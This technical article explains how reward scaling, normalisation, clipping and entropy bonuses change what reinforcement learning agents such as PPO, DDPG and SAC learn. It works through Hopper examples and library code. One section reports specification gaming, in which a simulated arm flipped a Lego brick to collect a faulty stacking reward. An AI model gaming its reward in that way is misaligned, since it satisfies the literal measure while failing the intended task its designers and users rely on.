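# How reward scale, normalisation and shaping change what reinforcement learning agents learn

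## What reward does a reinforcement learning agent train on?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after every action. A designer writes the rule that produces this number, hoping that an agent that earns a high total will also behave as intended. Software usually rescales the number, cuts off its extremes or adds to it before it reaches the learning algorithm, so an agent seldom trains on exactly the reward its designer wrote. Some of these changes alter which behaviour earns the most reward, while others affect only how quickly the agent learns that behaviour, or whether it learns it at all.

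A small simulated robot makes the parts concrete. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the reference page for one task in an open-source collection of training environments, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, which moves inside the physics simulator MuJoCo. Every 0.008 seconds the agent reads eleven numbers: the torso's height, four angles and six velocities. These make up the state (strictly an observation of it, since the robot's forward position is missing). The agent then chooses an action, which here means three torques between −1 and 1 for the three hinges. The environment returns a reward:

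$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The robot receives the 1 for every step on which it stays upright. The second term, $v$, is its forward speed in metres per second, and the last is a penalty for effort, equal to the sum of the squared torques times a small weight. The penalty can never exceed 0.003 a step, so the reward depends almost entirely on speed and staying upright. An episode terminates when the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Otherwise a time limit truncates it after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. A robot that stands still for the whole episode receives a total of about 1,000, and one that averages 2 metres per second receives about 3,000. If the moving robot falls after 100 steps, it receives only 300, much less than the robot that stands still.

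The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, nowadays a neural network. What training tries to raise is the return, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, define as the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (0.8 seconds of hopping) keeps 37% of its weight, and a steady reward of 3 per step over 1,000 steps adds up to about 300 instead of 3,000. The agent therefore trains on a different quantity from the episode score that people quote, even before any software changes the rewards.

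The value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ is the return the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better this push of the leg is than the policy's average push from the same posture. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate $V$ or $Q$ from the rewards.

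### How the main algorithms use rewards

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which runs the current policy for a while, updates the networks on what it has just collected, and then discards that data. Rewards reach the policy through the advantage. Where the estimated advantage $\hat A$ is positive, the update makes the action more probable, and where it is negative, less. With $\rho$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

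$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops improving once the ratio rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one. This clipping acts on probabilities and is separate from reward clipping, which many libraries also do.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) has a policy that outputs a single action for each state instead of a probability distribution over actions. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains a critic $Q$ towards the target $y = r + \gamma Q'(s', \pi'(s'))$, which is the step's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The primes on $Q$ and $\pi$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks. DDPG then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher critic estimates, so a reward affects behaviour only by changing the slope of $Q$ with respect to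 the action. Errors in the critic also change this slope. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that DDPG's critic comes to overestimate values on Hopper, because the policy moves towards actions whose values are overestimated. Their successor algorithm, TD3, trains two critics, uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target, and updates the policy less often.

SAC (soft actor-critic) adds an entropy bonus to the reward by design. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the policy maximises the sum of $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how randomly it chooses actions, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The critic's target includes the entropy term as well as the reward. SAC's objective becomes the ordinary one only as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Later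 versions adjust $\alpha$ during training to hold entropy near a chosen level.

Researchers still work with all of these algorithms. *SACn* (2025) extends SAC to returns over several steps, *HypEMBER* (2026) describes TD3 among its methods, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO.

### From the environment to the gradient step

The example below follows one reward all the way through the published code of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of these algorithms. PPO is training on Hopper, and the robot is moving forward at 2 metres per second with all three torques at 0.5. The example uses the library's operations and default settings, with made-up values of a plausible size for the running statistics and critic estimates.

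1. The environment computes $1 + 2 - 0.00075$, or about 3.00. A designer can alter the number here, by changing the weights of the terms or the conditions that count as a fall.

2. A wrapper, a piece of code around the environment that edits what passes through, may add a bonus or a shaping term, meaning extra reward for progress on the way to the goal. Plain Hopper has none, so the number stays at 3.00.

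3. If the user switches on the library's normalising wrapper, it divides the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted return and clips the result to between −10 and 10. With that estimate at 60, the 3.00 becomes 0.05. The wrapper keeps the original on the side for anyone who asks for it.

4. The experience-collecting code, Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, checks whether the time limit has just cut the episode off. If so, it adds the discounted critic estimate for the final state, to stand in for the rewards the robot would have gone on to earn. With an estimate of 5, the stored number jumps from 0.05 to 5.00. After a fall, the code adds nothing.

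5. On an ordinary step, the library compares the reward with the critic's expectations: $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. With estimates of 4.98 before the step and 5.00 after it, $\delta$ is 0.02, so the step went slightly better than the critic predicted. The advantage is this $\delta$ plus those of later steps, each further step shrunk by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$, about 0.94 at the default settings. Say it comes to 0.10. The critic's new target is the advantage plus the old estimate, here 5.08, a choice that the explainer *Generalised Advantage Estimation* calls the internally consistent one.

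6. The update itself, in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, takes 64 steps at a time, subtracts their mean advantage and divides by their standard deviation. If those are 0.02 and 0.08, the 0.10 becomes 1.0. A constant factor on all rewards cancels at this point for the policy, but it survives in the critic's squared error.

7. The code adds the policy's loss to half the critic's loss, computes one gradient for both, shortens that gradient if its length exceeds 0.5, and hands it to the optimiser, which changes the weights of the networks.

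By then, the original reward of 3.00 has become 0.05, then part of a 5.08, then part of a 1.0, and a user can change a setting at every stage. SAC has fewer stages. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.sac*, it takes the reward from the replay buffer, normalises it if there is a normaliser, and uses it directly in the critic's target, along with the entropy term. The code does not compute an advantage that could cancel a constant factor in the reward, and it does not limit the gradient's norm.

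### Changing the objective and changing the learning

Separate names help distinguish three things that people call "the reward". The intended objective is what the designer wants the robot to do. Gymnasium's stated goal for Hopper is to make hops that move forward. The task reward is what the environment's formula computes, 3.00 in the first stage. The formula has no term for hopping, so a robot that shuffled forward at the same speed, upright and with the same effort, would earn just as much. The training reward, here 0.05, is what the learning algorithm receives after the wrappers have run. The task reward can differ from the intended objective because of a designer's oversight, and the training reward can differ from the task reward because of a default setting that nobody checked.

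The optimal policy is similarly distinct from the learned policy. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return for a given reward, whether or not anyone ever finds it. The learned policy is the one a particular run produces after a finite number of steps from one random starting point.

A setting that affects the reward may change the objective or only what training reaches. It changes the objective if a different policy now has the highest expected return. For example, if the weight on Hopper's forward speed is set to zero, the best policy is to stand still with as little torque as possible, and no improvement in the algorithm will make the robot travel. A setting changes only the learning if the best policy stays the same but training produces a different policy than before. Schulman and colleagues trained PPO with and without its limit on policy changes, using the same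 task rewards, on seven simulated robot tasks that included Hopper. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit or penalty, pulled down by one task on which the trained robot did far worse than a random policy.

Changes to an agent's objective and changes to how well it learns can have the same visible result. A Hopper may stand still because that earns the most reward available, in which case it needs a different reward. It may also stand still because every early attempt to move ended in a fall, and so it learned a policy that earns 1,000 points when 3,000 were available. In that case it needs better training. Whether a setting changes the objective or the learning can also depend on the algorithm. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that reward scale does not affect the optimal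 policy in conventional reinforcement learning, whereas in SAC a change of scale needs a matching change of temperature. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore affects learning in TD3 but changes the objective in SAC if the temperature is fixed.

### When the written reward and the intention part ways

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. A proxy reward is the reward that the agent optimises in place of the intended objective. Formally, a proxy is hackable when some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the return under the reward the designer meant.

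Their leading example comes from a DeepMind experiment. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finished stacks, because random movement almost never produces one, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping. One version of the grasping reward they tried during design measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by one brick's height, the same as stacking would if the bricks are the same size, and is much easier than stacking.

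The flip may have been the best policy for that reward, or only the one that training found. If the reward depended only on the height of the bottom face, flipping earned as much per step as stacking and got there sooner, so it was optimal and the objective was wrong. Popov and colleagues, however, describe the faulty measurement as part of a grasping reward, which was one term among several. In the version they published, the agent receives 0.25 per step for a lifted brick and 1 per step for a finished stack. At those rates, an agent that never got past the grasping reward could collect at most 37.5 in an episode, while the policies that stacked reliably averaged over 100. Stacking would then still have been optimal, and the agent would have flipped the brick because training got stuck on a worse policy.

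Krakovna and colleagues blame gaming on the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. If they are right, a setting that leaves the objective unchanged can still lead to gaming by making training better at finding loopholes the reward already allowed. The stacking experiments show how much such a setting can improve training. With the reward unchanged, one network update per simulated step produced no progress on stacking after a million steps, even when the arm started with the brick in its grip. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps.

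## Why does multiplying every reward by the same number change what is learned?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number $c$ leaves the objective alone. A policy $\pi$ that had an expected return of $J(\pi)$ now has

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c\, r_t\Big] = c\,J(\pi)$$

because the constant comes out of the sum. If one policy had a higher expected return than another before the change, it still does, and the optimal policy is still optimal. With $c$ at 0.01, the Hopper that stands still scores 10 instead of 1,000, the one that travels at 2 metres per second scores 30 instead of 3,000, and the one that falls after 100 steps scores 3 instead of 300. Values, action values and advantages all change by the same factor.

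The argument requires $c$ to multiply every term the agent maximises, and in SAC it doesn't multiply the entropy bonus. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in games where agents reward one another for cooperating. Agents trained with one such method cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse when all the payoffs were scaled uniformly, because the size of the rewards they learned to give one another depended on the original scale. DDPG, TD3, and PPO without an entropy bonus have no such term outside the reward, so any effect of $c$ on the trained robot comes from the learning process.

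### Large values take longer to learn

Multiplying every reward by $c$ also multiplies the critic's targets by $c$. A critic with the same relative error then makes errors $c$ times as large, so its squared error is $c^2$ times as large. If the critic were a weighted sum of fixed features, with all its weights starting at zero, plain gradient descent would produce weights $c$ times as large at every step, and the relative error would fall just as fast as before.

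The gradient that reaches the early layers of a neural network is the error multiplied by the weights of the last layer. The error grows by a factor of $c$ with the rewards, so once those weights have also grown by a factor of $c$ to produce the larger values, the gradient in the early layers has grown by $c^2$. At $c = 100$, a learning rate that suited the original rewards is in effect 10,000 times too high for these layers.

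Adam, the optimiser that most of this software uses, removes most of that problem. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A constant factor in the gradient multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ alike and cancels, as Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger note in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021). But Adam then moves each weight at roughly the same speed whatever $c$ is, while the last layer has to travel $c$ times as far.

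*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) lists PPO settings that can be used to estimate how reward scale affects the critic's learning time. The critic has two hidden layers of 64 units each, and no hidden unit can output more than 1, so large estimates have to come from the 64 weights and one bias of the last layer. At a learning rate of 0.0003, one Adam step can raise the estimate by about 0.02 at most. A Hopper that steadily earns 3 per simulated step has a true value of about 300, which the critic takes about 15,000 Adam steps to reach. PPO makes 320 Adam steps for every 2,048 simulated steps, so this takes nearly 100,000 simulated steps. With $c$ at 100, the true value is 30,000 and the critic needs nearly 10 million simulated steps, five times as many as Henderson and colleagues ran. With $c$ at 0.01, it needs about 150 Adam steps, which is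 less than one round of data.

Until the critic's value estimates reach the scale of the returns, the estimated advantage of a leg push includes much of the reward the robot would have collected anyway, which makes it hard to tell a good push from a bad one.

When the scale is very small, each update can be large relative to the value being learned. At $c = 0.0001$ the whole value is 0.03, so a single Adam step of 0.02 can move the estimate by two thirds of it. The random output of an untrained critic is also about as large as the signal. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, put that noise at around 0.01.

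### One PPO update at three scales

PPO protects its policy from $c$ more directly. It subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. Stable-Baselines3's *PPO* page lists this step, along with value clipping, among modifications to the original algorithm that OpenAI did not document.

The table follows the Hopper step from the first section through one update at three reward scales. The library's normalising wrapper is switched off because it would cancel most of $c$. The table assumes that the critic has already learned values of the right size. It also assumes, for illustration, a policy gradient of length 0.3 and a critic gradient of length 6 at $c = 1$, with the critic gradient growing in proportion to $c$. The other rows follow by arithmetic.

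| | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |
| Critic's estimate | 2.99 | 299 | 29,900 |
| Critic's target | 3.05 | 305 | 30,500 |
| Advantage | 0.06 | 6 | 600 |
| Normalised advantage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Critic's squared error | 0.0036 | 36 | 360,000 |
| Length of policy gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Length of critic gradient | 0.06 | 6 | 600 |
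| Policy gradient after the joint limit | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Policy's step after Adam, as a share of a full step | 100% | 97% | 26% |

The three critics are equally good, but their squared errors differ by a factor of 100 million, so critic losses are not comparable across reward scales. Explained variance is a better measure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the quantities that practical PPO code monitors. It equals one minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of its targets, and $c^2$ cancels in that ratio.

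The policy and critic gradients are independent until the code clips them together, limiting the length of the combined gradient to 0.5. At $c = 0.01$ the combined gradient is below this limit, so it is unchanged. At $c = 1$ the critic's part makes it about 6 long, so the code divides both gradients by about 12. At $c = 100$ it divides both by about 1,200. With plain gradient descent the policy would learn more slowly by the same factors, even though the normalised advantages are identical.

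Adam is applied after the limit and mostly corrects for the smaller gradient. If the policy's gradient is 12 times smaller at every update, Adam's running averages shrink too, so the step is almost unchanged. At $c = 100$ the correction is weaker because of $\epsilon$. Hopper's policy network has about 5,000 weights, so a gradient of total length 0.00025 is about 0.0000035 per weight. That is less than the 0.00001 that PPO code commonly uses for $\epsilon$, and the policy's steps shrink to about a quarter of their normal size.

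Adam also cannot restore differences between batches that the gradient limit removes. Suppose a batch of 64 steps contains a fall that the critic did not predict. Because the critic's error is large, the limit shrinks the policy gradient more than it would in an uneventful batch, so the fall has less effect on what the policy learns. At $c = 0.01$, the limit would rarely apply and the fall would have its full effect. Where the policy and critic share layers, a large critic gradient can also dominate the direction in which those layers' weights change.

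How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *BRExIt* (2022), a paper on game-playing agents, compared limits of 5, 3 and 1. Agents improved faster early on with the higher limits, but they were more stable and ended up performing better with a limit of 1. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), which trains language models with PPO, also compared different limits, but the results were hard to tell apart. Neither paper varied the reward scale.

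Value clipping is more sensitive to $c$. It keeps the critic's new estimate close to its old one by also computing the loss for

$$V_{\text{clip}} = V_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{clip}(V - V_{\text{old}},\,-\epsilon_v,\,\epsilon_v)$$

and using the larger of the two losses. Once an estimate has moved by $\epsilon_v$ towards its target, that step of experience stops pulling it any further in the current round. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that PPO's limit on the policy applies to a ratio of probabilities, which has no units, whereas $\epsilon_v$ is an amount of value. The earlier library Stable Baselines nevertheless used the same number for both by default, a habit it inherited from OpenAI's code.

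With a clip width of 0.2, the clip has no effect in the table's first column, where the critic is wrong by 0.06. In the second column the critic is wrong by 6 and can correct about a thirtieth of its error in one round. In the third it can correct about a three-thousandth. A critic that must rise from zero to 300 by at most 0.2 per round needs about 1,500 rounds, or three million simulated steps, whereas Adam alone would need about 50 rounds. Stable-Baselines3 now has value clipping off by default and warns that it depends on the reward scale. Another library, skrl, also has it off by default, with a preset width of 0.2, according to its documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*.

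### Reward scales in DDPG

DDPG has no advantages to normalise. Its policy follows the slope of the critic's estimate, and that slope grows with $c$. The policy's last operation is usually a tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 so that it can serve as a torque. The tanh is nearly flat at its ends. For an input of 3 the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01, and for an input of 5 the slope is below 0.0002. The policy's gradient contains the tanh's slope as a factor, so a policy that outputs extreme torques in every state, called a saturated policy, has almost no gradient left to change it.

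With plain gradient descent, large rewards can saturate the tanh. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the policy's steps 100 times as long, so a few steps carry it onto the flat part of the tanh, where the gradient is too small to bring it back. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes the same process when the learning rate is too high, and calls it irreversible. But Adam cancels a constant $c$ in the policy's gradient too, so the link between reward scale and saturation is weaker in the software people actually run.

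Saturation also happens at ordinary reward scales. Bjorck and colleagues trained a DDPG-type agent from camera images on five simulated tasks, with 40 random seeds each. On a walking task, some runs never learned, and in the failed runs they examined, the average torque stayed close to its maximum throughout. Successful runs also started out saturated but did not stay that way. The most effective fix was to divide the policy's last hidden features by their length, which keeps the input to the tanh small. Together with other fixes, this cut the average standard deviation between runs by more than a factor of three across 21 tasks. In *The problem with DDPG* (2019), the policy soon became saturated on a toy task that gave no reward. In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the entropy bonus from SAC and found saturation on a simulated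 humanoid, where the inputs to the tanh were mostly far outside −10 to 10, but not on a simpler walker. Saturation is therefore a cause of failure, but none of these experiments shows that the reward scale causes it.

Henderson and colleagues varied the reward scale to find out what it did, because earlier work had often multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1, usually without much explanation. They trained DDPG on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes do not end when it falls, with five random seeds for each setting. They ran each scale with and without layer normalisation, which gives a layer's outputs a fixed mean and spread for every input. The policy and critic networks each had two hidden layers of 64 units.

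Very small scales harmed learning in both environments. In one example on HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn at scales below 0.01. A factor of 1 or 10 often did well, but results were otherwise inconsistent across environments and scales, and layer normalisation changed which scales worked. The paper presents this last result as a sign that the effect comes from deep networks and gradient-based training, which fits the arithmetic above. Layer normalisation fixes the size of the features that enter the last layer, so a change of $c$ disturbs the earlier layers less.

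Besides noise, another possible cause of the failure at small scales is the penalty on large weights in Henderson and colleagues' critic loss, which had a coefficient of 0.01. At a reward scale of 0.01, the squared errors shrink by a factor of 10,000 while the penalty for a given set of weights stays the same, so minimising the loss may favour small weights over accurate values. Adam cannot cancel this, because $c$ affects only one of the two terms. Henderson and colleagues did not test this explanation, but *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) reports a comparable effect in robot training. Multiplying the policy loss by 0.05 helped greatly to stabilise training, and the paper notes that a lower learning rate would not have been equivalent because of regularisers such as weight decay.

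These DDPG results are more useful as history than as guidance, because five seeds are few for an algorithm this erratic. At the default scale, the 95% interval for DDPG's average return on Hopper ran from 607 to 2,370. In the same paper, two groups of five runs of another algorithm, with identical settings, differed by a statistically significant amount. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) offers anecdotal evidence from engineering that DDPG learned inefficiently when rewards were on the order of 100. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) is better designed to answer the question. It tests reward scale in 1,008 runs, with seven scales and 12 seeds per setting, and measures how many powers of ten the scale can change by before a method's score drops below a threshold.

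### Methods that adapt to the scale

An algorithm can estimate the scale of its own values and correct for it, instead of relying on a search for a good $c$. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, PopArt, in 2016. PopArt keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critic's targets $y$ and trains the network to predict $(y-\mu)/\sigma$, a number of moderate size. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, it adjusts the last layer to keep the network's predictions in the original units unchanged. If $\sigma$ rises from 10 to 100, for example, it divides the last layer's weights by ten and adjusts the bias to match. The critic can then adapt to rewards that grow a thousandfold during training without learning everything again.

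Schaul and colleagues proposed a simpler correction, return-based scaling, which divides the critic's error $\delta$ by

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{V}[R] + \mathbb{V}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $G$ is the discounted return, and $\mathbb{V}$ and $\mathbb{E}$ are the variance and average over all the data so far. The discount factor $\gamma$ has a variance because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates the size of the critic's errors early in training. Suppose a Hopper earns about 3 per step, with a standard deviation of 1, and falls every 100 steps. The variance of $\gamma$ is then 0.0097 and the average of $G^2$ is about 15,400, so $\sigma$ is about 12. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies both $\delta$ and $\sigma$ by $c$, so $\delta/\sigma$ does not change.

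The formula has two terms because simpler divisors fail. The standard deviation of the rewards is 1 in this example, and it would still be 1 if every reward rose by 100, even though the values would be far larger and harder to learn. The standard deviation of the returns ignores their order, but returns that change smoothly are much easier for a critic to predict than the same returns shuffled. Schaul and colleagues scale the errors rather than the rewards so that the critic's values keep their original units. Many of the places where the factor could be applied are equivalent under plain gradient descent with a squared loss, but not when training uses Adam or limits the size of gradients.

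The scaling method was tested on 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark in which scores differ by many orders of magnitude. Without scaling, the average loss was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others. Scaling brought the losses for all the games into a narrow band. The method helped most when one network had to learn several values with different scales or discounts. If the critic learns from the first large reward before that reward has entered the scaling statistics, the update can be enormous.

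DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside the model, compresses large numbers instead. Its critic predicts the symlog of the return:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

Symlog compresses the table's three targets of 3.05, 305 and 30,500 to 1.4, 5.7 and 10.3, which a network can easily learn to output. If the critic trains on squared error, however, the compression distorts its value estimates, because it learns the average of the logarithms. For a state that leads to a return of 0 or 300 with equal probability, the average symlog is 2.85, which converts back to about 16 instead of the true average of 150.

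When training its policy, DreamerV3 divides returns by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only if that gap exceeds 1. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from setting the scale. The threshold prevents the algorithm from amplifying noise when rewards are rare and nearly all returns are close to zero, but it also means that the division cancels the effect of $c$ only while the gap exceeds 1.

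These devices do not depend on DreamerV3's learned model, so Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added them to PPO. They tested the devices together and one at a time on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. The devices helped when returns were badly scaled, but did little for PPO when returns were already of moderate size. On the control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, PPO did slightly worse with them. On Atari with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, as is usual, it did about equally well. When the Atari rewards were not clipped, the devices helped greatly and recovered most of the performance PPO had lost without clipping. Symlog accounted for most of that gain.

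A more recent design for continuous control scales the rewards themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present SimbaV2, a version of SAC that keeps the sizes of weights and features fixed and divides each reward by

$$\max\left(\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\epsilon},\ \frac{G_{\text{seen}}}{G_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_G^2$ is the running variance of the discounted return, $G_{\text{seen}}$ is the largest return so far, and $G_{\max}$ is the largest value the critic can represent. The second term matters once an agent consistently does well, because its returns then hardly vary and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would push the targets out of the critic's range. SimbaV2 does not subtract the mean reward, because shifting rewards can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length.

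SimbaV2 averaged a normalised score of 0.892 across 57 control tasks, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor. When Lee and colleagues removed only the reward scaling, the average fell to 0.852, with three seeds per task and overlapping error margins. On five MuJoCo tasks, whose returns vary widely, the score fell from 1.617 to 1.395, where 1 is TD3's level. On ten tasks with simulated muscles, it fell only from 0.847 to 0.840. Part of the loss may also come from SAC's entropy bonus, because removing the scaling changes the bonus's weight relative to the reward.

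### A drawback of normalised advantages

Dividing by a measured spread makes an algorithm insensitive to $c$, but it also discards information. In the table's middle column, the advantages have a standard deviation of about 5. Suppose the policy improves until no action is much better than another and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, nearly all of it estimation noise. The normalised advantages are as large as before, so PPO keeps changing the policy as much as it did earlier. With raw advantages, the gradient would have shrunk a hundredfold. Subtracting the mean can also make the update discourage a good action. If the batch has a mean advantage of 1.2, an advantage of 0.6 becomes negative, and the update makes that action less probable.

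Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, raise both objections and test the change on language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that it would soon come close to the best possible policy. With normalisation, the largest advantages kept growing as the model approached full marks. Without normalisation, they stayed small, the training reward was about the same, and the model did better on competition problems outside the training set. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, the gain was modest. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model was still far from the best possible policy, where their argument has less force.

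This evidence comes from another domain, where rewards arrive once, at the end of an answer. In the small test they are either 0 or 1, so the raw advantages have a known and convenient size. A simulated robot, by contrast, collects rewards at every step, on whatever scale the designer chose. Without normalisation, PPO's policy gradient would grow with $c$, as the critic's does, and only Adam would be left to cancel that growth.

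## When does reward scale change the objective itself?

In SAC, multiplying every reward by $c$ leaves the entropy bonus as it was, so it shifts the balance between the two terms of the objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

With the scaled rewards, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c\,r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big)\Big] = c\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_t + \frac{\alpha}{c}\,\mathcal{H}\Big)\Big]$$

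The $c$ in front does not affect which policy is best, and the rest is the original objective with temperature $\alpha/c$. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the temperature by ten. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the algorithm, uses this equivalence to drop the temperature from its equations and keep only a reward scale.

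A single choice between two actions shows how large the effect is. Suppose the better action is worth 1 more than the other. An agent that picks it with probability $p$ earns $c\,p$ plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its choice, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c/\alpha}}$$

At a temperature of 1 with unscaled rewards, the optimal policy picks the better action about 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by five raises this to 99.3%, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 52.5%. Without the entropy bonus, the optimal policy would always pick the better action, whatever the scale.

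*The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023) proves that, in tasks with many steps, the optimal probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ includes the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later. If $Q$ falls off quadratically around the best torque, the optimal policy is a bell curve centred on that torque. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes the curve ten times narrower, so the movement becomes more precise. Ma obtains a similar formula for algorithms that penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy, so reward scale changes their objective too. PPO's optional entropy bonus is different because the code adds it to the policy's loss after normalising the advantages, which cancels $c$.

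### Reward scales in the first SAC experiments

Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and performed badly. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor local optimum, which they attribute to a lack of exploration.

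Small rewards cause failure by changing the objective. When entropy outweighs reward, near-random movement is the best policy. Large rewards bring the objective closer to the ordinary one of maximising task reward alone, so its best policy would earn more task reward than the best policy under small rewards, but training fails to find it.

For their main soft actor-critic results, Haarnoja et al. (2018) tuned the reward scale separately for each task, and found that no other setting needed per-task tuning. They used 5 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, 20 for a humanoid with 17 torques, and 10 for another humanoid with 21. With unscaled rewards, the equivalent temperatures are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. One possible reason for the higher humanoid scales is that entropy adds up over joints. A uniformly random torque between −1 and 1 has entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so Hopper's three torques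 can provide at most 2.1 per step and the first humanoid's seventeen at most 11.8. The number of joints can't be the whole explanation, because the humanoid with more torques needed the smaller scale.

Researchers usually test a trained SAC agent with the randomness switched off, using the average action in each state. This raised the score on Ant, but it does not restore the ordinary objective, because the policy was trained for both reward and entropy, and its average action is not necessarily the one that maximises return.

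A reward scale that works on the standard benchmarks can be far from what another task needs. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) varied the scale on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. Agents performed well on the three benchmarks at scales between 1 and 10, but Minitaur needed rewards roughly 100 times larger. Units may explain much of the difference. The paper's reward for the real Minitaur measures progress in metres per step. At the robot's eventual speed of 0.32 metres per second and 50 steps per second, that is about 0.006 per step, whereas Hopper's reward, which uses metres per second, would be 0.32 per step at the same speed.

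### Automatic temperature tuning

Later versions of SAC remove the need to search for a scale by fixing the amount of randomness instead of its price. In their follow-up paper, Haarnoja and colleagues state the problem as maximising the ordinary return subject to a minimum average entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$:

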